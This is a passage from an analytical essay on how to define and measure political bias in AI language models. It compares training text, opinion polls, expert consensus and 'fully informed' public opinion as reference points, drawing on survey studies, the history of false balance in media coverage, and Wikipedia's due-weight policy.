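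Someone who favours leaving the model alone can fall back on a more modest position, that developers must make choices but can make them for reasons unrelated to politics, such as removing spam or making answers readable. This position is compatible with the objection that every model involves choices, because a spam filter that happens to shift the politics of a corpus differs from a filter designed to shift it. It also fits the order's focus on intention.

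Apolitical choices about how to collect and filter text can lead to different political results. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents varied between the corpora that Ceron and colleagues measured, although the corpora's makers were not aiming for any particular ratio. Two developers could both follow the rule and produce models with different leans. Neither would be guilty of favouritism under the rule, but the rule couldn't establish which model, if either, was unbiased, because each way of collecting and filtering text gives a different reference point.

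The attorneys general overreach when they claim that no adjustment companies make to obey the law or prevent harm reduces accuracy. Whether correcting a bias reduces accuracy depends on whether the bias was an error. Some corrections improve accuracy. In ZwillGen's example, early facial recognition systems had learned mostly from white men's faces and performed worse on women and people with darker skin until developers broadened the data. But Danks and London's analysis implies that a lender's predictions will get worse if the law forbids it to use a fact that helps predict repayment. The lender may still have excellent moral reasons to comply.

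Many requests have no correct answer, so changing a model's response to them can't make it less accurate. ZwillGen asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Sayyed would confine the FTC's theory to verifiable claims, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was told to use. That would make the theory much easier to apply, but it would exclude most of the political questions people argue about, including whether a city should charge drivers.

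### Matching the text and matching the world

The case for leaving the model as the data made it is most appealing when the text seems to record reality. The FTC describes AI models as working to "distill all of human knowledge". The three digital rights groups answer that, in the strictest technical sense, accuracy for a language model means matching the probabilities of the language it was trained on, which is not the same as matching the world. A model trained on a town's letters about a bypass could perfectly predict the text of the next letter and still contain little information about the traffic.

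Researchers studied the relationship between text and reality some years before chatbots, using word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and a program learns the numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, used embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They gave each occupation a gender score:

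score = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation of the occupation's similarities to all the gendered words. A positive score means the occupation appears in contexts more like those of "she" and "woman" than those of "he" and "man". Across 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of each occupation's American workers who were women.

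Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, found a looser relationship in embeddings made from Google News articles, where women's share of an occupation explained about half of the variation in its gender association. They also compared embeddings from different decades of the 20th century and found that the associations shifted as women entered more occupations. A faithful model is valuable for this kind of historical research because an embedding adjusted to treat all occupations alike would have hidden the change.

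These results partly support using the corpus as a reference point, because the text contained real information about employment that nobody had deliberately put there. But Caliskan and colleagues also found that, in the same embeddings, names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans. No employment table or census could make that association accurate, since it reflects how people wrote about others. The embeddings reproduced both patterns, so we cannot tell the fact from the prejudice by checking whether a model matches its text.

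An association that is accurate for a group can also produce errors about individuals. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and Caliskan and colleagues noted that Google Translate chose "he" when translating a Turkish sentence about a doctor and "she" for one about a nurse. If 90% of nurses were women, a translator that always chose "she" would be right nine times in ten, but its translations would contain no male nurses. Always choosing the most likely answer exaggerates the pattern in the data, as a low temperature does.

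Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) doubt that web text fairly records even what people think. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they argue that it over-represents dominant views, because each step in making a corpus favours people who already have a secure place in public life. Some people have less access to the internet. Others leave a site after harassment, or write on small blogs that crawlers are less likely to collect. The favoured sites have a narrow group of users. In 2016, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, and surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 9% to 15% were women. Word filters then remove some of what marginalised groups write about themselves.

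Social movements change how people talk about a subject, but a corpus contains many years of older text. A model trained on it may keep repeating views that much of society has since abandoned, a problem Bender and colleagues call "value-lock". A developer who leaves such a model unchanged gives those older views extra weight.

Bender and colleagues expect racist and misogynistic views to be over-represented, and this can be true even though left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in several corpora. A corpus may contain more articles for welfare spending than against it and also a great deal of casual prejudice, which a classifier of political documents would mostly miss. But Bender and colleagues infer much of the skew in views from who writes and who is left out, and that inference can be wrong. For example, young men dominated Reddit in 2016, but its users were more liberal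 than conservative.

Bender and colleagues want developers to select and document their text deliberately instead of taking whatever they find on the web. That would make the choices visible, and might include people whose writing crawlers and filters miss. Developers would also have to decide how much of the text should represent each group's views, which they can't determine by counting what already exists.

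## Matching public opinion

The argument for matching public opinion starts from political equality. In an election every adult has one vote, however much they write. A chatbot that reflects views in proportion to how often they appear in its training text gives the most prolific writers the most influence over answers that reach millions of users. Matching it to a good opinion poll would give each adult equal weight again. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, warn that widely used systems could "undermine democratic values" if nobody checks whether their values match society's.

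Public opinion is also a convenient target because pollsters already measure it. A developer doesn't have to decide whether a policy is a good idea, and outsiders can check the result.

### The first large measurement

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made this standard measurable. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, and used it to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. The models and results are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

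The researchers showed a model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token. They excluded the refusal option and rescaled the probabilities of the other options to add up to 1. If a model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.10, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, its opinion distribution is 75% A and 25% B. They calculated the public's distribution from the answers of Pew's respondents, weighted to correct for biases in the sample.

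Many of the questions have ordered options, such as "a great deal" down to "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore numbered the options from 1 to N and calculated the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving everyone by one option costs 1. A model's representativeness is the average, over all questions, of

1 − W/(N − 1)

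Suppose a survey question has four options and everyone in the country answers "a great deal". A model that always chooses the next option, "a fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, while one that always chooses "not at all" scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give both models the same score.

All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. On most topics, the gap between a model and the public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's models post-trained on human feedback matched the public less well than its base models did, and the groups they matched best were different. The base model davinci was closer to Americans with family incomes below $30,000 (0.801, where higher is closer) than to those with $100,000 or more (0.777). The post-trained text-davinci-003 was further from both groups,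 but slightly closer to the richer one (0.708) than to the poorer one (0.692). Post-training changed AI21's model much less.

Part of the drop came from excessive certainty. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which lowers its score even when that option is the most popular. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, while one that answers at random scores 0.9.

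In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that the models strongly tended to choose whichever option was labeled A. When they shuffled the options and averaged the results, the base models' answers were close to uniform whatever the question was. A model like that will seem to match whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. The same pattern appeared on the Pew questions, where base models had seemed to represent moderates and people on low incomes best. Those groups had the most even answers among the ideological and income groups. Santurkar and colleagues had reordered the options as a check and judged their results robust, but their ranking of groups now looks like weak evidence about whose views the training text contained.

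### Newer comparisons with the public

The finding that post-training moves models away from the public has held up better. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of lettered options by having models answer 59 Pew questions about the economy in their own words, as if in an interview. Another model then sorted the replies into Pew's categories. Separately, the researchers showed each model the options and asked it to estimate the percentage of people who chose each one.

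The table gives the percentage of answers that would have to change for a model to match the survey, averaged over the general public and six groups.

| Model pair | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

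The base models' sampled answers were closer to the public's in all three pairs, because the post-trained models gave much the same reply each time. Two of the three post-trained models were better at stating the percentages, and Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, did best with an error of 14.2. The base models' sampling error was about the same as the 27.1 that would result from giving every option an equal share, though they did clearly better than equal shares on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Pew ran the survey in 2019, and the models were trained on text written up to 2024 or 2025, so some of the error may reflect real changes in what Americans think.

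In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models against 20 sets of human responses. They found that post-training improved predictions of people's answers on questions where most people agree, but worsened them on questions where people are divided, as they are on most political controversies.

To test whether GPT-4 portrays the public with a political lean, Motoki and colleagues had it answer 19 Pew questions as an "average American" and compared its answers with those of real left-wing Americans. When left-wing Americans' average answers to two questions differed by ten points, GPT-4's tended to differ by 7.5 points and the real public's by 4.5. GPT-4's average American was therefore further left than the actual one, but with 19 questions this result is only suggestive, since the gap between 7.5 and 4.5 is roughly 1.7 standard errors.

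### Reweighting a skewed sample

Pollsters have skewed samples too, and they repair them by post-stratification, taking each group's share of the population from a source such as a census:

estimate = sum over groups of (share of population × support within the group)

Suppose 70% of the people who write about a policy are under 40, and 60% of these younger writers support it, compared with 40% of older writers. Support among all writers is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. If only 40% of the population is under 40, support after correcting for age is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%, so the majority is now against the policy.

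The correction gives each older writer a weight of 2 (0.6/0.3) and each younger one a weight of about 0.57 (0.4/0.7). This makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because it now depends heavily on a small number of older writers. By the usual approximation, 1,000 writers weighted this way are as informative as 700 unweighted ones.

A more serious problem is that the correction assumes people who write resemble people of the same age who don't. The 40% in the example is support among older *writers*. If support among all older people were above 43.3%, just 3.3 points higher, the true total would be over half and the correction would have given the wrong majority.

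The assumption is hard to believe for web text. People with strong views tend to post more about politics, and this is presumably true within each age group too. Reweighting by age removes only the part of Meng's correlation between opinion and inclusion that age accounts for. Reweighting by more traits would require information about authors that web pages often lack, and it still couldn't represent people who wrote nothing, because they left no text to weight.

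Some researchers apply the same repair to a model's output instead of its training text. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) gets a distribution of answers from the perspective of each of several groups, then combines them using census-style figures on the make-up of the population, so it needs no opinion data. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticizes an earlier method that used a separate language model for each community. That method assumes each model represents its community well, which the paper calls "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". This is the pollster's assumption applied to simulated people instead of writers.

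*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict how groups of Americans had answered recent polls. The best model's predictions were as accurate as interviewing 27 random members of the group. When the researchers also gave it the national results, its predictions were as accurate as interviewing 163. So the model was much better at predicting how a group differs from the country than at predicting where the country stands, which is a problem for estimating national opinion by combining simulated groups.

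### From a distribution to one answer

A developer who knew exactly what the public thought would still have to decide what a chatbot should tell one person. Suppose 45% of the public favours the car charge and 55% opposes it, and a user asks whether the city should introduce it. The developer could have the model favour the charge in 45% of its answers and oppose it in the rest, always state the majority's view, or describe the split.

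By matching a distribution, researchers usually mean sampling. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* defines this as a model giving an opinion 70% of the time if 70% of the population holds it. Out of 1,000 people who ask about the charge, 450 would hear that it is a good idea and 550 that it is a bad one. The model would get a perfect representativeness score, but two neighbours could get opposite advice by chance.

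Sampling each question separately can also produce combinations of opinions that nobody holds. If half the public wants both a charge on drivers and cheaper buses, and the other half wants neither, a model that matches each 50–50 split independently will give a quarter of its users answers that support the charge but oppose cheaper buses.

If the model states the majority's view instead, all 1,000 people hear that the charge is a bad idea. The model's representativeness score falls to 0.55, and the views of 45% of citizens never appear. The model answers as it would if everyone opposed the charge, and a six-point swing in the polls would reverse every answer.

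Describing the split counts each citizen once and doesn't push the user either way. But it only tells the user what people think the city should do, and a user deciding how to vote may want arguments about what it should do. It also changes what counts as a mistake, because a model that reports poll figures is making a factual claim and needs to be accurate about the public. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the public's distribution is itself an estimate, so a careful reply would also mention how uncertain it is.

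Current models do best when they describe public opinion rather than simulate individual people. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini to predict how 20 groups of Americans had answered 84 policy questions. In 77% of cases, asking the model directly for the percentages was more accurate than having it simulate 20 individuals. The simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much.

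Stronger models still make large errors when they work from memory. Bang and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen people a pollster would need to interview to do as well as each model. Across 961 questions from older surveys, GPT-6 Astra did as well as a sample of 21 people and Claude Fable 5.2 as well as a sample of 23. On polls from October and November 2026, after the models' training, the best model did as well as a sample of 49. When opinion splits 60 to 40, a random sample of 23 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points and a sample of 49 by about 7. Neither sample would reliably show which side has the majority on the car charge.

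Asking a second model helps little, because models share most of their errors. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Earlier polls are much more useful. For 44 questions that one pollster repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as surveying 286 people. A chatbot that describes public opinion should look up a recent poll whenever there is one.

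### Questionnaires and conversations

Most scores for how well a model matches the public come from multiple-choice questions, and few people talk to chatbots that way. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how much the format matters. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each proposition has four options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten had used prompts meant to make the models pick one of the four.

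When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, four of their ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 presented arguments for both sides. The forced answers were also unstable. Small changes in wording, such as asking for a model's "view" instead of its "opinion", could shift its position on the test's map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

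They then asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to take a clear stance in writing, such as a blog post. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in writing. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither did the reverse on any proposition. This looks like acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire contains, which survey researchers also see in people. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs multiple-choice questions with free-text ones partly for this reason.

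The models in these experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, and only two of them did the writing task. But *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also reports unstable scores, which shift significantly with both prompt wording and fine-tuning.

Defenders of forced-choice tests reply that free text is too expensive for experiments with millions of answers, and that models lean in much the same direction from one test to another. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes both points, citing earlier work by David Rozado. The results of Röttger and colleagues partly support the second, since both models they tested with different wordings stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten. Because the tests have artificial formats and may have calibration biases, Rozado has since combined them with other methods in *Measuring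 Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), including a comparison of models' language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

However, knowing the direction of a model's lean is not enough to match public opinion. A developer who aims for 45% support has to know whether the model is at 50% or 70%, and that figure changes with the wording of the question. Even the direction may not carry over to concrete decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models that leaned left on a questionnaire agreed most with centrist parties when voting on real Swiss referendums. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where people will use them and limiting any claim to that setting, which seems right. For a chatbot, this means reading its replies to ordinary questions.

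### Whether the public's distribution is neutral

Some poll questions have correct answers, such as OpinionQA's question on whether organic fruit and vegetables are healthier than conventionally grown ones. A model that matched the public on such a question would give wrong answers as often as the public does. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a perfect match could reproduce human biases, and they offer OpinionQA as a way to examine models, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized".

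One answer is to use public opinion only for questions of value. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restricts its definition of neutrality in this way, so that it covers whether to tax carbon but not whether the climate is changing. But values are hard to separate from facts in practice, because people's views on policy depend on what they believe the facts are. Someone may oppose the car charge only because they think it won't reduce traffic. The poll records their opposition but not the reason for it, and matching the poll is different from matching what the public would want if it were better informed.

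Stray and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that researchers keep comparing models with the distribution of public opinion, though hardly anyone argues that this distribution is neutral.

There is a decent argument that an unbiased model should match public opinion. On a question of value, a developer who departs from the public's distribution of views gives some people's views more weight than others', and should justify that to the people given less. Weighting everyone equally needs no such justification, because the result would be the same if any two citizens swapped places. An even split between the two sides fails this test. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% hold the other, giving each view half the answers gives each member of the minority nine times the weight of a member of the majority. Stray and colleagues balance the two sides equally in their own definition,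 but accept that one might sometimes prefer a balance proportional to the size of each side.

The argument is weakest where it moves from counting votes to supplying information. Democracies count each vote once at the end of a campaign, but people in them don't usually think that a party with 10% support deserves only a tenth of the chance to make its case. People who ask a chatbot about the car charge are in the position of voters during the campaign. If the model gives a minority view less space because few people hold it, fewer people will hear the arguments that might have changed their minds. The next poll will then partly measure the model's influence, and a developer who retrains on that poll is no longer matching an independent standard. Equal weighting is much more convincing when the model stands in for the public, as when a researcher uses it to simulate survey respondents.

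## Following the experts

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe wants to know about the vaccine, and an opinion poll is a poor source on that because some people know far more about it than others. A model that aims to be accurate therefore has to give more weight to those who are more often right. On this view, it is good for a model to depart from public opinion whenever the public is mistaken. The federal truth-seeking principle requires something similar on factual questions.

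The theory of group decisions gives the argument an exact form. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, with both equally likely at the start, and each voter gets it right with probability p, independently of the others. One vote for yes then multiplies the odds that yes is correct by p/(1 − p). Because the odds multiply, their logarithms add, and the most accurate rule is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

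log(p/(1 − p))

An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a layperson who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20. The expert should outvote ten laypeople who all disagree with her, but not eleven. Someone who is right 50% of the time gets no weight.

If 1,000 laypeople were each right 55% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time, far more often than the expert. The case for experts therefore holds only if laypeople tend to make the same mistakes or are wrong more often than right, as may happen when they have all read the same misleading headlines. Experts can share mistakes too, so a hundred economists who learned from the same textbooks may be worth far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

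### False balance in the news

Newspapers have often followed a different rule, which is to quote both sides and let readers decide. When the evidence strongly favours one side, this produces false balance, in which two positions get equal standing without equal support.

The best-known evidence comes from Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*. They searched the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002, and read a sample of 636 out of 3,543. They compared the stories with the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In the sample, 340 stories dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming:

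- 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes.
- 35.29% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution.
- 6.18% emphasised doubts about the human contribution.
- 5.88% presented only the human contribution.

Boykoff and Boykoff judged the second group closest to the science, so they objected to the proportion of space sceptics received rather than to quoting them. The timing supports them. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution. Balanced stories became more common from 1990, even though the IPCC published its first report that year. By then the subject had become more political, and a small group of sceptics had become prominent in the news. Reporters seem to have been responding more to the politics than to the evidence.

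The study is less convincing about the effect on readers. Boykoff and Boykoff argue that balance distorted public understanding, but Inkstain's blog post *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objects that surveys had repeatedly found that the American public accepted the scientific consensus.

Newspapers have since changed. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Among 2,662 articles that took a view on the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately, 5.6% gave natural causes equal standing and 4.2% denied or played down the human role. The comparison with earlier coverage is inexact, because this sample covered different papers and included letters and editorials. Because of the "value-lock" that Bender and colleagues describe, a model trained on the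 older articles could still present the cause of global warming as an open question.

Broadcasters had the same problem. For the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011), the geneticist Steve Jones consulted about 130 people, and a team at Imperial College London looked at some 9,000 news items. Jones thought the coverage was generally excellent. His main criticism was that programme makers sometimes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly, and so gave undue attention to marginal opinions about the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and climate change. He found that most staff without a science background thought impartiality always required a variety of opinions, while those with one replied that much of science is not contentious.

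The BBC had already added "due weight" to its editorial guidelines in 2010, so that minority views need not get equal treatment. In response to Jones, it agreed to appoint a science editor for BBC News, hold a science forum twice a year, train journalists in how impartiality applies to science, and run seminars with scientists.

The BBC's programmes were slow to change after its rules did. *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’* (Ponsford, 2014) reports Jones's complaint that the BBC was still making the same mistakes. In 2017 Lord Lawson, a former chancellor, made false claims about the climate on a BBC radio programme, and the broadcasting regulator later ruled that the interviewer had not challenged him enough. The BBC then sent its journalists a guide, which was published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (Hickman, 2018). According to the guide,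 journalists did not need a "denier" to balance the debate, just as they did not need someone to deny a football score. Sceptics could still appear in debates about how fast the climate would change or what governments should do.

The Imperial team also found a danger in deferring to experts too readily. Contributors expressed caution about scientific claims in only a minority of cases, and the source institution had issued a press release for three quarters of the broadcast news items about research. The BBC Trust therefore stressed that journalists should still scrutinise research and not exclude critical opinion. A chatbot that follows experts needs to reflect the balance of evidence in a field, which may differ from the latest announcement.

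### How far apart experts and the public are

Climate science might be an unusual case, but the two reference points also diverge in economics. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) compared the responses of a panel of 41 leading economists with those of representative samples of roughly 1,000 American households to 19 statements about economic policy. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by an average of 35 percentage points.

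Economists often answered "uncertain", which lowers the share who agreed but doesn't mean they disagreed. The last two columns of the table therefore show the published figures recalculated for only the people who took a side.

| Statement | Economists who agree | Public who agree | Economists, of those taking a side | Public, of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93% | 23% | 97% | 26% |
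| The NAFTA trade agreement left Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% | 100% | 55% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% | 17% | 83% |
| Chief executives are overpaid | 39% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| School vouchers would leave most students better off | 51% | 56% | 90% | 62% |

The recalculation changes some comparisons a lot. Economists look less critical than the public of executives' pay only because half of them were uncertain. Economists who took a side on vouchers were far more favourable than the public, although economists as a whole seem to agree with it. The average gap hardly changes, at about 38 points across the 17 statements with complete figures. *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans* lists small differences in wording between the two surveys, but they could hardly account for a gap of this size.

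Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* describes a smaller comparison a decade later, with ten new statements and only 100 members of the public. The average gap between economists and the public was 25 points among people who gave an opinion. The gap was 73 points on making it unlawful for large companies to charge excessive prices during a market shock, with 7% of economists and 80% of the public in favour.

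For a developer, then, choosing between experts and the public can matter more than any refinement of how to measure either.

Sapienza and Zingales also tested whether people would change their minds if they knew what economists thought. They told a new sample that nearly all economic experts agreed on three statements, then asked for respondents' own views. Support for the carbon tax rose from 23% to 26%, within sampling error, and support for NAFTA rose from 46% to 51%. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%. A chatbot that reports the experts' conclusion may therefore be right and still convince almost nobody. The study doesn't show whether explaining the experts' reasons would work better, because it told people only that the experts agreed.

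### Wikipedia's due-weight rule

Wikipedia has applied a version of this position for years. Its "due weight" policy requires editors to represent the significant views found in reliable sources, each in proportion to its prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with the public or with editors does not count. An article about the earth therefore leaves out the modern belief that it is flat, which has its own article.

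Under this rule, editors don't have to decide which view is true, but they still have to decide which sources are reliable. Suppose 80% of articles in transport journals favour the car charge and 40% of newspaper articles do. Supporters should get 80% of the space if only the journals count as reliable, but 60% if journals and newspapers count equally.

Critics say the list of sources is itself skewed. Elon Musk, whose company xAI launched the rival encyclopedia Grokipedia in October 2025, objects that Wikipedia treats "legacy media propaganda" as valid. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises a related complaint from academics that Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately young, white, Western men, and that similar groups often wrote the sources they cite.

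A list of sources can be politically uneven and still be fair, since outlets on one side might be less accurate. To find out whether they are, editors need an independent record of errors and corrections. If they instead judged an outlet by its agreement with sources already on the list, any skew in the list would perpetuate itself.

Grokipedia's articles are written by a language model, xAI's Grok. Vlahos and colleagues compared them with Wikipedia's articles on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. They gave each politician the scores that political scientists had assigned to their party on nine dimensions, such as economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality. Four language models (Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek) then rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers used regression to estimate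 how the ratings varied with each dimension while holding the others constant.

The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, although for Grok the difference was small. In Grokipedia, politicians one standard deviation further to the economic right were rated 0.22 higher on average, while those one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality were rated about 0.1 lower. In Wikipedia, the same increase in support for LGBT equality raised the average rating by 0.08, and economic position had no significant effect. The nine dimensions together explained 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia.

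These results are suggestive, but the judges are a weak point. They gave identical ratings to only 24% of articles, and Claude rated 25% of articles neutral while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. Nobody checked the ratings against human ones. The definition of neutrality in the instructions also came from Wikipedia's policy. When Vlahos and colleagues removed it for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, which suggests the definition had limited influence. But the judges may still have learned what a neutral encyclopedia sounds like from Wikipedia, a prominent source in many corpora. Grokipedia's articles also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for a loaded phrase.

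The audit partly supports Wikipedia's critics, since the judges did find a lean towards socially liberal politicians. It also suggests that replacing Wikipedia's editors and their sources with a company's model changed the direction of the lean and made it stronger.

### The politics and values of experts

The main objection to following experts is that they have political views too. Sapienza and Zingales asked both groups about inequality and government intervention, and found the economists much more liberal than the public. To see whether this explained their disagreement, they compared the economists with Democrats in the public sample who had at least moderate trust in markets and gave similar political answers. The gap on the policy statements shrank only from 35 points to 30, so by this rough measure, political views don't explain most of the disagreement.

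That source need not be superior knowledge. On the carbon tax, Sapienza and Zingales argue that economists assume the government will return the revenue to people fairly. When they asked supporters of car standards whether they would switch if the government promised to cut other taxes, only 17% said yes. Of the rest, 51% did not trust the government to return the money. These people doubted a political assumption, on which economists have no special authority. They were not ignorant of the economics, since 70% of the public expected the standards to make cars more expensive.

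Experts and laypeople may also answer different questions. Among the economists, 92% agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. The public gave similar answers to both, at 46% and 43%. A chatbot that reported only the 92% as expert support for the stimulus would mislead people who cared about whether the benefits would exceed the costs.

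The deeper part of the objection concerns values. Economists can estimate what a trade agreement does to average income, but their training doesn't settle how much a gain for many consumers should count against the loss of some workers' jobs. Boykoff and Boykoff ran into this difficulty in the less often cited half of their study, which found that 78.2% of 367 stories about what to do about global warming gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent, or voluntary and mandatory, measures. Boykoff and Boykoff treated this as false balance too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the press had given false balance to the science, but objects that they confused what science has found with what people ought to do. This seems right. A climate scientist can say how much warming a delay would cause, but whether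 to accept that warming also depends on who would pay to prevent it.

Even on factual questions, some experts deserve more deference than others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when the subject has stable patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Medical diagnosis may meet these conditions, but long-range political prediction does not, and experts have a poor record at it.

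All these difficulties apply to the invented example in which 80% of transport specialists favour the car charge. The specialists probably know better than most people whether the charge would reduce traffic. They may also care more about congestion than about what the charge costs a night-shift worker, and the 80% figure reflects both their knowledge and that preference.

### What the public would think if it knew more

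One reply is to keep the public's values and add the missing knowledge. In the 1990s the political scientist Scott Althaus used American election surveys to estimate "fully informed" opinion, which is what the public would think if everyone knew as much about politics as the best-informed people who share their social characteristics.

The method needs a survey that asks for opinions, records traits such as age, income and race, and includes a quiz on political facts. A simple version, again with invented numbers, uses one trait. Let K be a person's quiz score, from 0 to 1, and let D be 1 for people who drive into the city and 0 for everyone else. A regression then finds the equation that best predicts support for the car charge:

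support = 0.45 + 0.30K − 0.20D − 0.10(K × D)

The last term is essential because it lets knowledge affect drivers and non-drivers differently. Moving from the lowest knowledge score to the highest raises support by 30 points among non-drivers but only 20 among drivers.

Next, suppose both groups have an average score of 0.5. Predicted support is 60% among non-drivers and 35% among drivers. If drivers make up 60% of the public, total support is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 35% = 45%, the same as in the poll.

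The simulation then sets K to 1 for everyone and leaves D unchanged. Predicted support rises to 75% among non-drivers and 45% among drivers, so overall support is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 45% = 57%. Althaus did this with many traits at once, and for yes-or-no questions he used a form of regression that keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.

The informed public in this example would back the charge, but by much less than the specialists' 80%, because it would still include drivers, who would keep their own interests. The method's main attraction is that it gives each group its full share of influence without needing an expert to say what the right policy is. It also doesn't always favour one party. Althaus found that informed opinion was more liberal on some social questions, such as abortion, but more conservative on the size of government.

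The regression is limited because it compares different people rather than following the same people as they learn. Drivers who score well on the quiz may also be more interested in politics or read different newspapers, and either could explain their support for the charge. If so, teaching other drivers the facts might not change their views. Sapienza and Zingales's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, though being told what experts think is much less than being well informed. In the later survey of economic opinion, people who rated their own knowledge highly were no closer to the economists than anyone else, but self-ratings measure knowledge less well than a quiz does.

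The designers also have to choose what the quiz covers. Someone can know which party controls the Senate but nothing about traffic, so a general political quiz may not measure the knowledge that matters for the car charge. If the designers write questions about congestion but none about household budgets, the simulation will show what people would think if they knew more about congestion.

### Experts as authors of standards

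Another approach is to have experts decide what a fair answer looks like while leaving the opinion itself open. Goldfarb and colleagues, most of them at the company Forum AI, did this for chatbots' answers about the news. They interviewed senior people from fields such as intelligence, journalism, law and economics about how they had judged real answers, and wrote a set of standards based on the interviews. Other experts used these standards to label new answers, and the researchers then adjusted an automated judge built on a language model until it reproduced those labels.

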